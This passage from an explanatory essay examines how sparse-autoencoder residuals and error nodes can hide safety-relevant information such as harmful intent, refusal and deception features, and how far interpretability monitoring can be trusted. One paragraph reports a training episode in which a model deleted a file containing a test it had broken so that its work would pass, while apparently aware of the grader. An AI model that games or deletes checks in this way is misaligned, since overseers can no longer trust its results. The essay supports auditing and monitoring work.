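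Engels and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tested their method on artificial data. In the more realistic test, they used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, so they knew every feature in them. They removed some latents to imitate absent features, added noise to the activations to imitate a dense part, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate introduced error. The method's estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and its estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions.

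Engels and colleagues also tried activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once. Their method measured nonlinear error even when absent features were the only source of error. They suspect that random directions don't resemble a language model's features closely enough, which is plausible because other evidence suggests that language models respond differently to the two. Still, nobody knows how closely packed the rarest features are, so some of them may be in the nonlinear part.

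The method can also overestimate the dense part. It assumes that the SAE's own mistakes are not linearly predictable, so it counts any linearly predictable ones as linear error.

### Error nodes in circuits

A circuit is the chain of features a model uses to compute an answer. Researchers who trace circuits with SAEs usually keep the residual, because discarding it at one layer changes what later layers compute. They write each activation as the reconstruction plus the residual, and include the residual in the circuit diagram as an "error node".

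Error nodes can hold a large share of the variance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 100 at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. On its task prompts, the error node's share ranged from 6 per cent at layer 0 to 53 per cent at layer 22.

Many recent circuit studies use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder has a similar sparse dictionary, but it predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward block (its MLP) from the block's input. The error node is the block's actual output minus the transcoder's prediction. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, this error term is unique to each input, so researchers must compute it separately for each prompt.

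Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such a replacement for an 18-layer language model, using transcoders whose latents can contribute to several layers. Without error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoders missed, the largest replacement agreed with the original model's next token on 50 per cent of test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. With error nodes and the original's attention patterns held fixed, the replacement matches the original exactly on the prompt being studied. This match is no evidence that the circuit is complete, because the error nodes make up for anything missing.

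Error nodes have outgoing connections in these diagrams but no incoming ones, so a researcher can see that a node pushed the model towards an answer, but not what caused it to. In the 18-layer model, 39 per cent of the influence in the diagram passed through error nodes, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. With ordinary single-layer transcoders of the same total size, the figure was 63 per cent. These percentages measure influence on the output, not variance, so they aren't comparable with FVU.

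### What happens without the error nodes

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tested the importance of error nodes on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited its performance on the task. Removing those from the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks did less damage. This difference is partly expected, since each block adds only one contribution, while the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far.

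In 2025, researchers examined the role of these nodes in Gemma-2-2B using sentences such as "The girl that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girl" rather than the nearer noun, "assistants". They scored the altered model on how strongly it preferred the correct verb form. A score of 1 meant it preferred that form as strongly as the intact model did, and 0 meant it did no better than the model with every component fixed at its average.

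Replacing the residual-stream error with its average at the last token of each sentence, in all but the final two layers, cut the score to 0.13. With the errors still at their averages, restoring about 25 of the most important latents at layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought the score back to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 had little effect. In a separate test, replacing the errors only in layers 11 to 18 cut the score to about 0.3.

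The errors in the middle layers seem to matter largely because latents at layers 18 and 19, including one for plural subjects, depend on them. The researchers thought it most likely that the model builds some features over several layers, and that SAEs don't pick out the half-finished versions as features. A simpler explanation is that the errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. The researchers found this less likely because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss features needed for a very common grammatical task.

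These results are preliminary. They cover one task in one model, and the researchers kept only about 16,400 of their 50,500 sentences because the score was unstable when the intact model had a weak preference. Models can also compensate for a removed component, which makes the component look less important than it is.

A more basic objection is that restoring the error may only undo damage done by the SAE. Reconstructions can be unlike anything later layers received in training, and Gurnee found that SAE errors disrupt GPT-2 more than random errors of the same size. If this is why the later layers fail to compute the plural-subject latent, restoring the error will help even if the error contains no feature of its own.

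The researchers replied that the error seems to contain information about the particular sentence. When they swapped the errors between the singular-subject and plural-subject versions of a sentence, the model moved towards the other verb form. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. If the SAE had learned the plural-subject feature but reconstructed it at 90 per cent of its proper strength, the other 10 per cent would be in the error, and swapping errors would still push the model towards the other verb form. A more informative experiment would restore the linear and nonlinear errors separately. If only the nonlinear error helped, damage by the SAE would be the more likely explanation, although an absent feature that overlaps with others could give the same result.

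### Equal residuals with different contents

Two SAEs for the same model can have equal FVU but quite different residuals. In the middle layers of Gemma, nonlinear error depends mainly on L0, so a wide SAE with few active latents has more of it than a narrow SAE with many. If both have the same FVU, the narrow SAE must have more linear error, and it is probably missing more features that a wider dictionary could find.

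The nonlinear share of the residual also depends on the text the SAE was trained on. On Gemma-2-9B, this share was larger for the clinical-text SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* than for the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The paper attributes the difference to linear features of clinical language that the specialised SAEs had learned and the general ones had left out.

The clearest sign of such a difference across models comes from Delisle and Tan's experiment with bypassing the dominant direction. The bypass helped Qwen-2.5-7B far more than the other models, so a good part of Qwen's residual existed only because its SAE had used latents on that direction.

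Suppose researchers match Models A and B at an FVU of 0.22. Features missing from the SAE account for 0.03 of this in A and 0.12 in B, while dense structure and error introduced by the SAE account for the remaining 0.19 and 0.10. B's SAE has therefore left out four times as much feature variance as A's, despite the equal FVU, and its count of deception features is more likely to be too low.

Researchers can look for such a difference by fitting the linear prediction to each model's errors on the same text and checking how much FVU falls when they widen each dictionary at a fixed L0. If FVU falls quickly for B but barely changes for A, B probably has more features that its SAE has missed. Neither check would reveal the features Olah had in mind, because even 100 million of them might change FVU by only a tenth of a percentage point.

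## Whether the residual can hold safety-relevant computation

An unexplained residual of ordinary size is large enough to contain a mechanism that matters to safety. Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions and vary equally along all of them, and an SAE explains 90 per cent of the variance. The unexplained 10 per cent equals the variance of about 410 dimensions. Losing one dimension would lower FVE by only 0.024 percentage points, yet one dimension can carry a yes-or-no signal, such as whether a request is harmful.

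Uneven variance leaves even more room in the residual. If the variance of principal component $i$ is proportional to $1/i$, the weakest 2,400 or so components account for 10 per cent of the total variance, and training on squared error puts little pressure on an SAE to reconstruct them. Real errors, though, usually include a little of many directions instead of all of a few.

Prediction loss is no better at revealing a rare mechanism. If omitting the mechanism raises the loss by 1 nat on each token where the model uses it, and that is one token in 100,000, the average loss rises by 0.00001 nats. Researchers who match two models' delta CE to within 0.01 nats could overlook a thousand such mechanisms. More careful measurement would hardly help, because if the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens, distinguishing a rise of 0.00001 nats from zero takes about 10 billion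 independent tokens. On text where the model uses the mechanism on one token in 20, the average loss would rise by 0.05 nats, and about 400 tokens would be enough to detect it.

This arithmetic doesn't show that a real residual contains anything important. To find out, researchers have to choose some safety-relevant information, confirm that it is in the activation, and check whether the reconstruction preserves it.

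### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for harmful requests. They trained linear probes, which classify each activation using a weighted sum of its entries, at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak text, and innocent requests that quoted harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used disguises absent from the training set.

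Probes on the raw activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. No single SAE latent could separate even the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they generalised less well to the unfamiliar prompts than the raw-activation probes did.

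Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions. Compared with probes on the raw activations, performance fell by these amounts:

| SAE | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these figures are differences in AUROC, the probe on Gemma Scope reconstructions misranked about one in 20 pairs of unfamiliar prompts, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe on raw activations. On familiar prompts, the SAE seemed to lose almost nothing. Perhaps the reconstruction keeps enough superficial cues to separate familiar prompts but degrades the signal that stays reliable when the disguise changes.

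Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that sparse probing doesn't test whether an SAE is complete. He argued that even with a perfect decomposition, probes on a few latents might not generalise better than ordinary probes. This is a fair criticism of the results with 20 latents, because harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once. But the objection doesn't explain the gap in the table, because a perfect SAE would reconstruct the activations exactly, leaving no gap.

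The gap does not appear in every task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tried to predict when GPT-2 would fail to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. A classifier using all 24,576 latents had an AUROC of 0.933, against 0.929 for one using the raw activations. The best single latent reached 0.839, so the latents kept the information but it was spread over many of them.

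Researchers can't tell from fidelity scores which of these cases they are in. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal L0 but differ in what a linear probe can still recover. The proof uses two reconstructions of the same two-dimensional activations. Their squared errors match because each gets a different coordinate wrong by the same amount, but each distorts a probe that the other leaves intact.

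Deshpande found the same effect in GPT-2. He trained pairs of SAEs with the same initial weights and data, and gave one of each pair an extra penalty for changing what linear probes would predict. Across three pairs, the penalty reduced the average distortion of probe predictions by about 11 per cent, while reconstruction error changed by no more than about 0.3 per cent. The SAE trained with the penalty was clearly better on only roughly two thirds of random probe targets. Two language models matched on FVE could therefore differ in how much information about harmful intent their SAEs preserve.

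### The text an SAE learns from

Much of what an SAE leaves out depends on its training text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* using the refusal direction, which is the difference between a chat model's average activation on harmful instructions and its average on harmless ones. Earlier research had shown that this direction largely controls whether a model refuses.

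They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on general text, mostly from the web, and the other on conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings.

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Delta CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
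| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

Each SAE explains about 81 per cent of the variance in the kind of text it was trained on. But it took more than 32 latents from the web SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's most relevant latents fired at the end of harmful requests, while the web SAE's included one for the end of assistant responses and one for line breaks, often in chemistry text. A researcher counting refusal features would get quite different results from the two SAEs, even though both describe the same layer of the same model.

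The residual's share of the refusal direction is easy to calculate, because an average of activations is the average of their reconstructions plus the average of their residuals. If $r$ is the refusal direction, $\hat{r}$ the same difference computed from reconstructions, and $r_e$ the difference computed from residuals, then

$$r = \hat{r} + r_e, \qquad \frac{\lVert r-\hat{r}\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert r_e\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

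The fraction on the left is the relative error of the reconstructed refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues found that this error was clearly higher for the web SAE, which therefore left more of the refusal direction in its residual. The training text mattered more than the model's chat training, since an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. These results come from one small model, with a single SAE for each combination of model version and training text.

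Recovering only part of the direction may be enough to reproduce its effect. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs trained on six base models to the corresponding chat models. On chat text, the unexplained variance rose by about 7 to 8 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, the best combination of 64 latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured about a quarter of that direction's squared length. Yet in one of two causal tests, this combination influenced refusal as strongly as the full direction. The other three quarters may not be in the residual, because the SAE had more than 65,000 other latents that could represent it.

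The medical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* show how much a general dictionary can miss in a specialised field. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained them on about 195,000 clinical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens. They explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope's SAEs and recovered more of the prediction loss. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and disturbances of taste. The best-described Gemma Scope latents on the same material included ones for "often", "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

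Part of that advantage may arise because clinical text is narrow and needs fewer features. The formula for explained variance also ignores any constant error in the reconstruction. Still, the result was similar in the earlier experiment by Li, Yu and colleagues, where continuing to train an SAE partly on safety text raised the variance explained on such text by 11 points. So at least some of what a general SAE leaves in the residual on safety-related prompts is structure that the same number of latents could have captured. Some of that structure may concern the format of the prompts rather than safety.

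### Traces of fine-tuning documents

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026), a workshop paper, provides the most direct test of the residual. It studies whether a model's activations can be used to tell if a particular document was in its fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into its reconstruction and its residual, then trained a detector on each part. In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detection was weaker from the reconstructions than from the full activations, and detectors trained on the residuals recovered much of the lost signal.

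Detection worked better from the residual than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model architectures. Differences in activation length, document length or vocabulary did not explain this, nor did chance, according to a test with shuffled labels. An auditor who looked only at SAE latents could therefore miss evidence that a developer had fine-tuned a model on dangerous documents.

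A detector can succeed on the residual even if the language model doesn't use the information the detector finds. The SAE can also make information easier to detect in the residual than it was in the activation. In the earlier example of a deception latent that misses weak signals, strengths of 0, 0.5 and 3 leave errors of 0, 0.5 and 0. A single threshold on the error separates the weak deception from the other two cases, but no single threshold on the original strength does. The detector would be relying on the SAE's mistake, although the information came from the activation.

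### What Anthropic has reported about coverage

SAE features are now part of safety assessments of large commercial models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the practical tools used in its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, the company monitored features for deception, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and distress in training transcripts, according to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that model's system card.

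The Mythos Preview card gives an example of a feature that appeared to be missing. During training, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted the file containing that test. The model never mentioned grading in its written reasoning. Anthropic used an activation verbalizer to describe the model's activations in ordinary language, and the descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of tokens. The SAE had active features for knowingly breaking rules and for possibly illegal or harmful actions, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader.

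Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer's output because the signal appeared on so many tokens. It suspects that its SAEs missed the feature, possibly because they were too small to learn it. If so, counting grader-awareness latents would have given zero for a model that represented a grader on a tenth of its tokens in this episode.

The verbalizer may instead have picked up the topic of grading from the prompt, whose instructions tied most of the reward to making the tests pass. The information could also have been spread over several latents with other labels rather than left in the residual. Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected the model's output.

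A concept can also be missing from both the count and the residual of the layer that researchers examined. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the same outside summary, describes an SAE trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, at a single stage of post-training. That SAE would miss a feature that exists only in other layers or that forms later in training.

### Why the missing part may not matter

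The capacity argument applies equally to a residual that contains nothing useful, since 10 per cent of the variance would still amount to 410 dimensions if it were pure noise. Explanations of the residual's structure are also tentative. For example, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* only proposes that sparsity penalties leave some real structure behind, because nobody has identified the features involved.

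Some of the lost information may be irrelevant to the model's output or even harmful to it, as Zeng and colleagues argue for their SAE, which improved on the intact model's predictions. But a component that doesn't help predict the next token on ordinary web text could still matter several tokens later, or on the rare prompts that concern an auditor.

A complex behaviour such as deception would probably also involve many features, and an SAE is unlikely to miss all of them. In the Mythos Preview episode, an auditor who followed the rule-breaking features would have found the deleted test even without a latent for grader awareness. This is more reassuring for investigating a transcript than for comparing counts, because a count of one kind of feature can be badly wrong even when related features are present.

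Linear probes on raw activations avoid this problem because they don't depend on a dictionary. The DeepMind probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, and Smith and colleagues expect such probes to be a way to monitor advanced models with little compute. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could match several apparent advantages of SAE probes, such as finding spurious correlations in datasets. A developer that only wants to detect harmful requests can therefore ignore what its SAE leaves out.

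A probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, and it gives a score for that concept, not a count of the model's features. Researchers count SAE features partly because they hope to find things they did not know to look for.

There is good evidence that residuals contain safety-relevant information, but much weaker evidence that models use it. The closest example of computation in the residual comes from the earlier experiment on subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B, where removing the errors in middle layers disrupted later features. None of the safety studies described here has shown that a harmful behaviour depends on a mechanism that exists only in the residual.

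### Checks to publish with a feature count

Researchers can make a matched count more credible by measuring fidelity on safety-relevant text as well as general text. For the SAE that Kissane and colleagues trained on web text, this would have shown a drop of more than five points in variance explained on chat. For deception features, the text should include conversations where the model has a reason to deceive, because averages over harmless conversations would hide rare failures, as averages over web text do.

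If researchers know a relevant direction, they can also measure fidelity along that direction alone. For a unit vector $w$, such as the refusal direction scaled to length one, the unexplained fraction is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_w = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top(x-\hat{x})\right)^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

In the example with 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, an SAE that lost one direction completely would have an $\mathrm{FVU}_w$ of 1 along that direction, but its overall FVE would fall by only 0.024 percentage points.

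Another useful check is to run the same probe on the activation, its reconstruction and its residual. If the residual is $e = x-\hat{x}$, a linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ gives

$$w^\top x + b = w^\top\hat{x} + w^\top e + b$$

so its score divides exactly between the two parts. Researchers should first apply the probe unchanged, then train a new one on each part, because the two tests can disagree. Suppose harmful prompts score 4, harmless ones score 0, and the probe's threshold is 2. If the reconstruction keeps 40 per cent of the signal, harmful prompts score 1.6. The unchanged probe misses all of them, while a retrained one separates them perfectly. The information is still there, but later layers, which nobody has retrained, may not respond to the weaker signal. AUROC would not show the difference, since it depends only on the order of the scores.

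These invented AUROC values illustrate how researchers might interpret the retrained probes:

| Activation | Reconstruction | Residual | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.55 | The SAE has kept the information |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | The SAE has left much of it out |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Both parts contain it |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.60 | The signal is clear only when the parts are combined |

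The bottom row can occur when the SAE adds an error to the reconstruction. The residual then contains the same error with the opposite sign, and the two errors cancel only when the reconstruction and residual are added.

The test prompts should differ from the training prompts, since the DeepMind gap was about 25 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. Researchers should also repeat the controls from the fine-tuning study, including shuffled labels and probes that use only the length of the activation. To find out whether the model uses the information, they can replace the activation with its reconstruction, add back only the part of the residual along $w$, and check whether the model's behaviour becomes more like the intact model's. For comparison, they can instead add a vector of the same length in a random direction.

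Researchers comparing two models should use the same prompts for both and report each model's results. If using the reconstruction lowers a harmful-intent probe's score by 0.002 in Model A and 0.048 in Model B, equal FVE is poor evidence that their feature counts are equally complete. These drops don't provide a correction factor for the counts, because a good probe score can come from one latent or from hundreds.

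The count should come with an estimate of recall, based on a list of known concepts as described earlier. The list should include rare concepts, since the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested mostly missed the rare features. Researchers can find candidate concepts with methods that don't use the dictionary, as Anthropic did with the verbalizer and grader awareness.
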